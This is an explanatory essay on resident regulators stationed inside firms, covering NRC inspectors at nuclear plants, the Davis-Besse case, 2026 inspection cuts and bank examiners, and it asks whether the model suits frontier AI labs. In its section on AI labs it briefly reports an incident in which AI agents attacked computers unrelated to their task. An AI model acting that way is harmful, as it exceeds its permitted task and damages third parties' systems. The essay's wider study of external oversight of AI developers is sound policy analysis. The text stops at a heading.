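# Resident Regulators Inside Private Firms, and Whether the Model Fits Frontier AI Labs

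## What a resident regulator is

A resident regulator is an official, or someone else acting for the state, who normally works inside the firm they oversee. Most regulation relies on written reports and occasional visits, but in a handful of industries governments have stationed their own people on site. The United States keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants, slaughterhouses and nuclear weapons sites, and examiners at its largest banks. Arms-control treaties have also put foreign inspectors in private factories.

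Jeffrey Steward and Arsalan Muneeruddin work every day at the Clinton Power Station, a nuclear plant in central Illinois owned by Constellation Energy, a private company. They answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Their office inside the plant is officially a small patch of federal land, according to IPM Newsroom's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant*. They may enter any part of the plant, day or night, and they aim to see all of its rooms every two weeks or so. They also drop in on the overnight shift.

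An NRC brochure (Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority hosts a copy online) describes a resident inspector's usual morning. The inspector passes through the same security checkpoints as everyone else, goes to the control room, where the operators explain the state of the reactor, and sits in on a meeting where plant officials go through the day's work. The NRC's regional office gets a status report every morning. For the rest of the day, according to the NRC, residents read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, ask plant workers whether they have safety concerns, and check that the plant has fixed problems it has already found.

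A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70 (reproduced by FindLaw), requires Constellation to provide the office and to give the residents "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The suggested office size is 250 square feet, about 23 square meters, and the Commission brings its own furniture and communication equipment. Unfettered access, at Clinton and in other industries, means the right to go wherever, and see whatever, a regular employee can, without notice or escort. Inspectors still have to show identification and follow the plant's security and radiation rules.

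### Visitors, auditors and designees

A periodic inspector visits at intervals. The NRC uses periodic inspectors as well as residents, sending teams from its regional offices to the plants. These teams' inspections tend to be broader in scope than the residents' work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (ROP stands for Reactor Oversight Process, the agency's inspection scheme). A visiting team may well know more about a given subject than the two residents on site, but it cannot provide continuous oversight, meaning oversight by ongoing presence or an unbroken flow of information. When the NRC trimmed its inspections in 2026, it kept two residents at each operating plant and made the regional visits smaller and less frequent.

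An incident at Clinton illustrates the value of continuity. One January the reactor shut itself down abruptly. At first the residents knew only that it had happened. They asked questions, and as details came in, the cause turned out to be an electrical fault 17 miles away. The residents could watch the company's staff work this out and judge how the staff went about it, whereas a visitor arriving a month later would have read the finished explanation.

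A hired auditor may also have a desk on the premises and read confidential files. But the company chooses the auditor, signs the contract and can hire a different one next time, even where the law requires an audit. Who pays is a less reliable way to tell auditors from regulators, because regulated firms often pay for their regulators too. Michael Bennett, who has written on how this style of regulation might apply to artificial intelligence, notes that fees from regulated firms are the standard way to fund regulators in industries like finance. A bank that pays these fees still has no say over which examiner it gets.

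Designees are harder to classify. A designee is a private person, often the firm's own employee, whom the regulator authorizes to make findings on its behalf. Aviation relies on designees, and an engineer on an aircraft maker's payroll may certify for the government that a part meets the rules. Because this engineer works inside the firm every day and acts for the state within narrow limits, designees could fit a loose reading of the definition. But the firm also decides the engineer's pay and promotion. It seems better to reserve the term "resident regulator" for people whom a government or an international body sends in from outside, and to treat designees as a different answer to the same problem, which is that the regulator has too few experts of its own to check everything.

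### What a resident has besides a desk

Bennett treats physical residence, such as an inspector stationed in a control room, as one optional feature of a broader approach he calls "dedicated continuous supervision". Supervision consists of rights to information and discretion over how to use those rights. It is continuous to the degree that information reaches the regulator often, through reports, live data, unscheduled inquiries and regular meetings, and dedicated to the degree that particular staff attend to one firm.

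On this view, residence is the most extreme form of dedicated supervision, and whether to use it is a practical question. Reactors are physical, so someone should be near them. Bank supervisors can do nearly everything remotely. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, still tends to station staff permanently in the banks, while the British regulators tend not to.

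Without information rights, an inspector with access to a plant could see its pumps but not read what its engineers had written about them. Bank supervisors have the broadest such rights. According to GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of a longer paper by the legal scholar Peter Wills, they can review a bank's internal documents and risk assessments and interview its employees at all levels.

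Even with rights this wide, the regulator depends on the firm. A supervisory team of a few dozen cannot read everything a large bank produces, so it works largely from material that the bank's own staff have selected and summarized. Regulators forbid finance workers to discuss business over personal email, but two colleagues can still settle something in person and leave no record. The law therefore often adds a candor duty, which requires the firm to give the regulator complete and accurate information and sets penalties for lying or obstruction. An inspector can find a leaking valve by walking past it, but needs the firm to be honest to learn of a worrying calculation in somebody's files.

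Discretion means the inspector decides what to examine. Bennett argues that it follows almost automatically from information rights, since a power to demand more than the standard reports is useless until somebody chooses what to ask for. Discretion also guards against gaming, because a firm that knows exactly which figures the regulator will check can work on those figures and neglect the safety they are supposed to measure.

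The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices US securities trading under government supervision, is an example of continuous oversight with most of the discretion removed. It receives automated reports of all transactions in the US securities markets, and its software searches them for signs of manipulation. No periodic inspector could match that coverage. But software can only handle data in a standard form, and Bennett objects that this kind of monitoring misses odd or unexpected matters that a person asking open questions might find.

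One drawback of discretion is that supervisors have real power, at times with limited accountability. Wills acknowledges this in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), although he believes they often use that power well.

A regulator who spends a long time at one firm learns things that are hard to learn any other way, such as how the plant's equipment behaves, who in the building understands it, and which managers play problems down. Muneeruddin told the reporter that one day he wishes he had a degree in electrical engineering and the next day a degree in mechanical engineering. Staying at one firm also changes how the two sides behave, because each knows it will deal with the other next month and that a trick now will make later work harder. This arrangement takes a lot of staff. Bennett concludes that the full model makes sense only where accidents are very damaging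 and the firms are few, and he finds it only in nuclear power and finance. Residence by itself is more common. Federal inspectors, for example, work in American slaughterhouses every day the line runs, but their task is much narrower than a bank examiner's.

Stop power is the power of the inspector or the agency to halt an operation or withhold an approval the firm needs. At nuclear plants, the resident inspector usually takes a significant safety problem to the plant's operators for correction and reports it to NRC management, rather than halting operations directly. The agency then considers whether the matter calls for enforcement. Withholding approval is less visible and may be more effective. Bank supervisors, in GovAI's summary, can evaluate a new product before it reaches the market and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Without stop power, inspectors could watch a disaster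 develop and be unable to prevent it. The resident inspector need not hold this power, but the firm has to believe that somebody will use it.

### Capture

Officials who spend years inside a firm are also at greater risk than visiting inspectors of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the interests of the firms they oversee. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, where he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Writers now distinguish material capture, which works through careers and money, from cultural capture, which works through a shared outlook. An examiner who hopes for a well-paid job at the bank, for example, has a reason to go easy on it. Even without such an incentive, after years among a firm's engineers or bankers,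 who may have higher standing, an inspector starts to see problems as they do and to find their excuses reasonable.

Residents are plainly exposed to the cultural form. The discretion that makes them useful makes the damage worse, and so does secrecy, since supervisors usually promise to keep what a firm shows them confidential and outsiders therefore cannot easily tell a patient inspector from a captured one. (The same conditions can hide an inspector who is needlessly harsh, which Bennett mentions as a lesser danger.)

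Regulators have a few standard defenses. A rotation limit caps how long an inspector may stay assigned to one firm or site; the NRC's limit is seven years. A cooling-off period is a time after leaving the regulator when an inspector may not work for a firm they oversaw. Rotation mainly keeps inspectors from coming to share the firm's outlook, while cooling-off periods mainly reduce the influence of a possible job offer. Rotation also loses some of the knowledge that long assignments are meant to build, so every agency that uses it has to choose how much knowledge to give up for that protection. Inspectors can also keep some social distance in their daily work. Muneeruddin says you can be friendly with the site's employees "but you can't be friends", and he will not take them out to dinner or visit their homes.

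### Four questions to ask of any case

Since the features come in different mixtures, the word "resident" alone says little about how strong an arrangement is. Four questions bring that out.

1. What legal hook admits the inspector? A legal hook is the instrument that obliges a firm to admit the regulator. It may be a license, as at Clinton, or a bank's charter, a meat plant's grant of inspection, a contract or a treaty. A firm that cannot operate without its license is in no position to turn the inspector away. A firm that has merely signed a contract can let the contract run out.
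2. What does the firm owe the inspector? At Clinton it owes at least a room and the run of the plant. In other places the obligation extends to internal documents, interviews with staff or advance word of the firm's plans, and a candor duty may or may not cover what the firm hands over.
3. What can the inspector stop? Here it matters who holds the power, since the person on site may have to persuade headquarters first. It also matters whether anyone has used it.
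4. How has the arrangement failed? Capture is one way. There are others that need no bad faith at all. After the financial crisis of 2008 critics of bank supervision complained that close study of individual banks had led to neglect of the risks that arise between them. A perfectly independent examiner can make that mistake.

These questions became practical for artificial intelligence in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) should take in embedded evaluators, who are private outside assessors working inside an AI company under an agreement with it. He was responding partly to an incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI had attacked computers unrelated to their task. By October, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that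 tests AI models, had laptops and office space at Anthropic. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Like those inspectors, METR's researchers work on site, but they are there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

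## Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors at power plants

The NRC began stationing inspectors at power plants because its traveling inspectors spent so little time there. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) that the traveling inspectors worked out of five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their working hours at plants. They spent the rest preparing for inspections and evaluating them afterwards.

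In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, began a trial in which two inspectors relocated to cover four reactor sites between them. The trial ran until October 1976, the NRC's commissioners approved a permanent program in 1977, and twenty inspectors took up posts at plants in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC wanted inspectors to know the plants better, check plant staff and equipment for themselves, and respond faster when something went wrong.

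In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC had planned to have 49 inspectors at resident sites by the end of that September but had 40, partly because it had diverted staff to the accident. It then planned for 157 inspectors at 86 sites within a year. According to a later NRC summary, its post-accident action plan called for at least one resident per site, more where a site had several reactors, and residents at construction sites once a unit was 15 percent complete. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident.

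Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC counted about 150 residents in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and at reactors under construction. Two inspectors on 40-hour weeks would cover fewer than half of the 168 hours in a week even if their shifts never overlapped, so residents check a sample of the plant's activities.

### The law, step by step

The operating license subjects the company to the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's regulations. If the company breaks them, the NRC can fine it or modify, suspend or revoke the license.

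Section 161(o) of the Act lets the Commission require records and reports from license holders and inspect what they do under their licenses, but it does not mention resident inspectors. The NRC established the residents' rights in Part 50 of its own regulations, which it can change through rulemaking. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, would amend Part 50 and several other parts.

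The inspection rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the company to let the NRC inspect its records, premises, activities and nuclear materials. According to FindLaw's text of the rule, the company must also give the inspectors a heated and lit office, free of rent and for their exclusive use. Nobody outside the office should be able to see or hear what goes on inside, which matters when a plant worker comes in with a complaint.

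The rule on "immediate unfettered access" compares inspectors with plant employees because people who commented on the draft asked for the comparison and NRC staff agreed. The staff also did not want resident inspectors to spend their time escorting other NRC visitors. One company told the agency that if an inspector arrived unannounced outside working hours, it might have to call in an escort, and that this "minor delay" did not conflict with the rule. The NRC's regional offices worried about such readings, so the agency's lawyers issued guidance on what "immediate unfettered access" meant.

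The rule also forbids the company's employees and contractors from announcing an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Without this ban, a guard at the gate could phone the control room, and the inspector would only meet operators who were expecting a visit.

A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.9, sets out the duty of candor. Information a company gives the NRC, and records the rules require it to keep, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. A company that identifies information with significant implications for public health and safety must also notify the NRC's regional office within two working days.

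Rule 50.9 applies to the company, while Rule 50.5, on deliberate misconduct, applies to individuals, including employees, contractors and consultants. They may not deliberately cause the company to break a requirement or deliberately give the NRC or the company information they know is materially incomplete or inaccurate. The NRC can bar violators from licensed nuclear work. Rule 50.5 requires actual knowledge, which later mattered in the Davis-Besse case.

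Under the NRC's Rule 50.7, a company may not fire or otherwise punish an employee for reporting a possible violation, whether to the NRC or to the company itself, or for refusing to take part in one. A worker who suffers retaliation can seek a remedy through the Department of Labor, and the NRC can separately penalize the company. A company also cannot use an employment contract or a settlement to stop someone from going to the NRC. Many reports to the NRC can start with the resident inspectors, since they are the NRC staff whom plant workers actually meet.

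### What residents do with their time

After the control room visit and the plant's morning meeting, residents carry out inspection procedures that the NRC prescribes. For equipment alignment, an inspector follows a safety system through the building and checks that its valves and switches are in the right positions. Other procedures cover fire protection, preparations for severe weather, refueling shutdowns, and the extra risk of taking several pieces of equipment out of service at once. Residents choose which system or room to examine under each procedure.

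Resident inspectors are also the agency's first source of information when something happens, and their assessments go into public quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

One of these procedures gives residents more influence than their lack of authority to stop operations suggests. When a safety pump develops a fault, the company's engineers decide whether it can still do its job, and a resident checks their reasoning. The license includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and how long the reactor may run without it. If the engineers concede that the pump would fail when needed, that time limit takes effect. If it expires before the repair is finished, the company must shut the reactor down, even without an order from the NRC.

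### From a finding to a shutdown order

The Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000, determines how the NRC handles a problem after an inspector finds it. The NRC introduced it because its earlier grading system had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective, according to NRC staff in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

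Inspection starts with the baseline program, which every plant receives however well it performs. The program covers reactor safety, radiation safety and security, which the NRC divides into seven "cornerstones", such as preventing the events that start accidents and keeping the barriers around the fuel intact. Residents do part of the work and regional specialists do the rest. In 2000 the baseline took about 2,165 hours a year per site. According to *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, which responds to a 2026 staff paper, it peaked near 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012 and was about 2,010 before the latest cuts.

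An inspector who finds a problem asks whether the company fell short of a standard it should have met and, if so, whether the lapse was more than minor. Minor violations normally stay out of the public report, but the company must still correct them.

Any problem that is more than minor goes through significance determination, which assigns it a color. For reactor equipment, the color usually depends on how much the fault raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. Roughly, analysts estimate the yearly chance of core damage with the fault present, subtract the normal yearly chance, and multiply by the fraction of a year the fault lasted.

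| Color | Added chance of core damage in a year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

Suppose a plant's yearly chance of core damage is normally 20 in a million, and a broken pump raises it by 80 in a million, to 100 in a million. If the pump stays broken for five weeks, about a tenth of a year, the added chance is 8 in a million and the finding is White. If it stayed broken for a full year, the finding would be Yellow. This calculation does not work well for security, emergency planning and radiation protection, so the NRC uses decision charts for them. A company can contest a proposed color above Green before the agency makes it final.

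The great majority of findings are Green. Companies also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which get colors too. The NRC chooses its response by entering the findings and indicators in a table called the Action Matrix. A plant with nothing worse than Green gets only the baseline inspection. One or two Whites bring a supplemental inspection into the causes. A Yellow, or several Whites in the same cornerstone, brings a broader inspection. A single Red brings a long diagnostic inspection by a large team and close attention from senior NRC officials.

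The last column of the matrix is for plants whose performance the NRC considers unacceptable, and the agency does not let those operate. The NRC can also order a shutdown outside the matrix at any time, effective immediately if safety requires. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. Such orders are rare. Companies usually shut down a troubled reactor themselves, and the NRC then sets conditions for restarting it.

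### Davis-Besse

The best-known failure of this system happened at Davis-Besse, a reactor in northern Ohio operated by the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid. If one of the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid cracks, water seeps out and leaves acid that can eat into the steel. In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the structural steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding in the pressure. According to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*, an NRC official named Virgilio said he believed the plant's safety systems would have averted a disaster if they functioned properly, but he still considered the hole a first step toward a major accident.

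The NRC had inspectors at Davis-Besse during the years the hole grew. They could not have found it on a walk through the plant, because the lid sits under insulation inside the containment building and people can get close to it only when the reactor is shut down. But they had other signs. Rust and boric acid kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors in the containment building, and crews repeatedly had to clean boric acid off the air coolers. During the 2000 refueling shutdown, the company's engineers photographed rust-colored deposits that had run out of the openings around the lid. The NRC's later inquiries found that its staff at the site had seen the engineers' report and not pursued it. A task force the agency set up after the discovery concluded in 2002 that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. Until then, the NRC had rated Davis-Besse a good performer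 under its oversight process, needing only the baseline inspection.

In 2001, after cracked nozzles were found at another plant, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors what they knew about their own nozzles. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by December 31. FENOC preferred to wait for its next refueling shutdown, in the spring, and assured the agency that its past inspections of the lid had been good enough to rule out a serious problem.

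Those assurances were false. The Justice Department later alleged that employees had lied about inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000. According to the indictment, they falsely wrote that engineers had been able to inspect certain areas of the lid and that corrosion control procedures had been completed. Two of the men were also charged with giving the NRC photographs with misleading captions.

The residents' mistakes and the company's falsehoods made each other worse. The NRC staff had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of 2001, but dropped it when FENOC offered to stop in mid-February. The hole was discovered a few weeks after the shutdown. If FENOC had admitted that its engineers could not see much of the lid, the agency would have had little reason to wait. A resident who had followed up the rust-colored deposits in 2000 could have shown headquarters that the company's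 account was inconsistent with the evidence.

The agency's reluctance to use its power to stop operations also contributed. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money. The inspector general also thought the staff had in effect demanded proof of danger before acting, when the law required the company to give reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman rejected this account.

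The NRC rated the damage Red and did not let the reactor restart until March 2004. In April 2005 it imposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million, then the largest in the history of the US nuclear industry. In January 2006 the company accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a case if the defendant meets certain conditions. The agreement required it to pay another $28 million and help prosecute its former employees. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reports that FENOC could not legally recover the civil penalty or the $28 million from its customers. The company also admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to persuade the NRC that the plant was safe to run past the end of 2001.

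The $28 million consisted of penalties, restitution and community service projects, according to Corporate Crime Reporter. Prasoon Goyal, a design engineer, also made a deferred prosecution agreement. Two former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a contractor, Rodney Cook, went to trial under the general federal law against false statements. Juries convicted Geisen in 2007 and Siemaszko in 2008, and acquitted Cook. Geisen and Siemaszko received fines and probation.

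The NRC also used 50.5 against Geisen, barring him from the industry for five years for deliberate misconduct. Its own licensing board threw out the ban in 2009, and the Commission let that decision stand. The criminal court had allowed jurors to convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, but 50.5 required the NRC to prove that he knew the truth. An engineer who signs a false statement without checking it can therefore be hard to punish under this rule, although the company remains liable under 50.9.

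### Fewer inspection hours

A 2024 law and a 2025 executive order led the NRC to cut back its inspections. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to make its oversight more efficient. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which orders a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. It also directs the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and its security rules to reduce "unnecessary burdens". According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the order sets deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for license renewals, and enforces them by limiting the fees the NRC can collect.

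In February 2026 the agency announced a reorganization into three business lines: new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. Each combines licensing with inspection, which the agency had kept separate. Two days later its staff proposed cutting yearly inspection hours at a typical site by 38 percent.

| Inspection area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Change |
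|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem correction, indicators, event follow-up | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The staff argue that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have occurred at about half the rate of the early 2000s, despite a slight rise in the latest years. The average number of findings worse than Green each year has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before. The staff gave less weight to the number of Green findings, since it depends partly on how inspectors apply the threshold. This is decent evidence that the plants improved, but the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year or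 more at the time, so the figures cannot show how they would perform with 1,245 hours. The staff concede that they cannot calculate exactly how many hours effective oversight needs.

They also warn that without large team inspections, some hidden defects may go unnoticed and the agency may be slower to recognize the early signs of a plant in decline. Both problems occurred at Davis-Besse.

The commissioners approved the plan on March 25, 2026, with changes listed in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They kept a team inspection of how well companies find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to abolish, but made it smaller and only every three years. They also cut engineering inspections more than the staff had proposed. The staff wanted to replace the existing inspections, which average 280 hours a year, with a 175-hour inspection every year. The Commission made it every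 three years, or about 58 hours a year. Crowell had voted for the staff's version and wanted no further reduction until the NRC had reviewed how it worked.

The plan also raises the threshold for a more-than-minor finding. In most cases a problem must now have had some actual impact. If a fault reduces a system's safety margin but the system still works, the inspector will treat it as minor. The company still has to fix it, but the public report will not include it. The head of the NRC's Midwest region, which covers Davis-Besse and Clinton, did not concur with the staff paper. Crowell supported the new threshold but favored keeping the team inspection, partly because of a dissenting staff view that raising the threshold while abolishing the inspection would let problems grow unnoticed. He argued that the NRC needed inspectors from outside the site to examine how a company handles its problems,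 beyond what the resident office could do.

The change in security is even larger. By 2028 the NRC will phase out the mock attacks it has led to test each plant's guards, and the companies will run the drills while the agency observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

### Whether the residents are spared

Officials said before the vote that the cuts would not affect resident inspectors, Ella Nilsen reported for CNN in *Trump has undermined the agency*. The cuts do not affect their posts, and the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) still describes them as the agency's "essential eyes and ears".

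The residents' work does change. Their own baseline inspections shrink by a net 232 hours a year. The staff expect them to spend 40 to 80 hours on the new engineering inspection and about 60 on areas such as emergency preparedness and security. Those numbers predate the decision to hold the engineering inspection only every three years. Regional specialists used to do much of this added work, and the Commission told the staff to train the residents for it as needed. In their remaining time, the residents are available for inspections after incidents and to cover gaps at other sites.

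This makes residents a larger part of a smaller system and leaves the plants with less of the specialists' expertise. At Davis-Besse, people who knew the plant did not understand what they were seeing. Crowell warned that experienced NRC staff are "not necessarily fungible" and that short training courses cannot easily replace them. However, NRC staff found that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to find serious problems in their daily work than the large team was. Ten years of inspections of problem correction produced 972 findings. Twelve were White, and none of those came from the team.

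The promise of two residents covers only the large reactors operating today. The NRC has not decided whether the next generation of reactors will have residents.

The agency's workforce has also shrunk, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to GAO figures in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the NRC's changes. Nine in ten departures were resignations or retirements, and most of the officials and outside parties GAO spoke to were not worried about safety. Crowell was worried, and in May 2026 he told senators that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He said the most senior staff had left and that interns and fellows would replace them.

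### The dispute over independence

Congress set up the NRC in the 1970s to be independent of the president's day-to-day control. In 2025 the White House required it to submit its rules to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, for review and approval. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* argues that this review, together with the licensing deadlines, has opened nuclear safety to political aims. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Nilsen that the orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told her that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. Macfarlane compared this with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, where the government had let the plant's owner largely police itself.

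Ho Nieh, the current chairman, denies that the agency is lowering its standards. He told senators that there would be no "rubber-stamping" of reactor designs, and a spokesman told Nilsen that the NRC could later adjust inspection hours based on safety performance. Stephen Burns, another former head of the agency, said that a reduction was not wrong in itself, but that the NRC had to check afterwards whether it had been right. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which supports the aim of faster and more consistent regulation, cautions that the revisions must not weaken public confidence in the NRC's independent oversight.

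None of the critics cites a case in which the White House told an inspector what to find. The residents still work for the NRC, and the access rule still applies. But the White House can influence their working conditions, such as how much specialist help they get and how willing headquarters is to act on bad news. Crowell worries about headquarters' willingness to act. Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the NRC had focused too much on licensing new plants and not enough on the ones already running, and he sees the agency's focus shifting to new plants again.

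In November 2026, the NRC published a final rule setting strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, in which opponents can challenge an application, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Two weeks later, the agency moved to limit its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts created in 1957, to the reviews it believes the law requires. The committee would lose the right to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

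The NRC plans to finish its own assessment of the inspection cuts in December 2028. Crowell had asked for earlier checks, including a list of signs that would show the cuts were doing harm, to be ready by the end of 2026.

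## Bank examiners stationed at large banks

For decades, the United States has kept examiners on the premises of its largest banks, even though there is little to inspect physically. The dangers are in loan files, trading positions and computer models, so examiners spend their days reading reports and questioning managers. Their teams are far bigger than the pair of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant.

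The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve do most of this work. The OCC, a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. The Fed, the country's central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks. At JPMorgan Chase, for example, the OCC oversees the main bank and the Fed oversees the parent company. The Fed must rely on the OCC's reports about the bank as much as possible. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, has at times kept a few of its own monitors at the largest banks.

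### Charters, examinations and secrecy

The OCC's legal authority rests on the charter that a national bank needs to exist. Under 12 USC 481, the Comptroller appoints examiners who may examine a national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, look into all its affairs and question its officers under oath. If a company affiliated with the bank refuses to let them in, the bank can forfeit its charter.

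A companion section, 12 USC 484, reserves "visitorial powers" over national banks to Congress, the courts and those whom federal law authorizes. The phrase is an old term for the right to inspect a corporation's books and make it obey the law. The Supreme Court decided in 2009 that a state can sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law but cannot inspect the bank at will. The current Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, cites this restriction in asking California to exempt national banks from its climate disclosure laws, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Challenges California's Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). If the OCC overlooks something inside a national bank, a state inspector is therefore unlikely to find it.

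A third provision, 12 USC 1820(d), requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The OCC (2025) restated this requirement in a bulletin on community banks. In September 2026 the agencies made nearly 200 more banks eligible for the 18-month cycle, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*.

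None of these laws mentions resident examiners. The agencies chose to spread the yearly examination of the largest banks over the whole year and to assign each bank its own examiners. The OCC could withdraw its examiners from a bank without changing any rule, as long as it still did the yearly examination. The NRC's regulations, by contrast, require a power company to provide an office for resident inspectors.

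The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 gives the Fed authority over bank holding companies, including the power to collect information and issue orders. The Board of Governors in Washington holds this authority and delegates the daily work to twelve regional Reserve Banks.

Lying to examiners is a crime. Anyone who "corruptly" obstructs the examination of a financial institution faces up to five years in prison under 18 USC 1517. In 2018 the Dutch bank Rabobank's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct an OCC examination and forfeited more than $360 million. Its executives had concealed weaknesses in its controls against money laundering. But prosecutors must prove a corrupt purpose, and the statute does not require a bank to volunteer information. The NRC's candor rule is broader in that respect.

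The agencies keep examination reports, ratings and most findings confidential, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts them from public requests. This material belongs to the agency, so the bank may not publish it either. A bank can also show examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else.

### A year with one bank

The best public description of the examiners' work is *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), by economists and officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It draws on interviews with supervisors, internal guidance and records of how staff spent their hours. In 2016, the New York Fed supervised twelve of the sixteen firms on the Fed's list of the largest and most complex.

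In 2014 the New York Fed's team for each of these firms had between 8 and 21 people, 12 on average. Each team worked with an average of nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash. A senior supervisory officer leads the team and deals with the firm's chief executive and board. Financial analysts deal with the chief financial officer, and other members deal with the heads of the business lines or the chief operating officer.

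Before 2011, the New York Fed's risk specialists moved from firm to firm as projects came up. It reorganized that year because the financial crisis had convinced it that examiners focused too much on a firm's controls and too little on how the firm made money. The share of risk specialists who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one firm rose from under 5 percent to over 30 percent.

Each year, the team starts by judging which risks at its firm are biggest. The senior officer then uses that judgment to write a supervision plan, which the firm does not see. For the largest firms, a committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and reviews the plans with the teams twice a year. About half the teams' work concerns a single firm. The rest compares several firms on the same subject, such as whether each has enough capital to survive a recession, partly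 so that supervisors notice risks the firms share.

The team spends most of its time on what the Fed calls continuous monitoring. It can ask for any report the firm produces and receives many without asking, some of them daily. It reads them mainly to spot changes. Members also meet managers, sometimes with no fixed agenda, and ask questions like "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They may ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

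When a team sees a possible problem, it can look into it informally or open a formal examination. Teams often prefer the informal route because it is quicker. In a formal examination, the examiners send the firm a letter requesting information, write a memo setting out what they will test, do the work, present their conclusions at a closing meeting and send a report. In 2014, the equivalent of 189 full-time staff worked on the largest firms. Of these, only 25 were on formal examinations of individual firms, while 113 were on routine monitoring and other tasks.

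Until the mid-2010s these teams spent roughly 90 percent of their hours inside the firms, usually in space the firm set aside for them. By 2014 this had fallen to about 55 percent because the New York Fed was moving them permanently into its own offices. The teams could now use the firms' systems remotely, so they had much less reason to be on site. The New York Fed also wanted supervisors of different firms to talk to each other and to be more independent of the people they supervised. In a 2009 review, the finance professor David Beim had pressed the New York Fed about this independence.

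Each of the Fed's New York teams is dedicated to one firm but is not based there. The OCC kept larger teams on site, including about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012.

### Pressure without publicity

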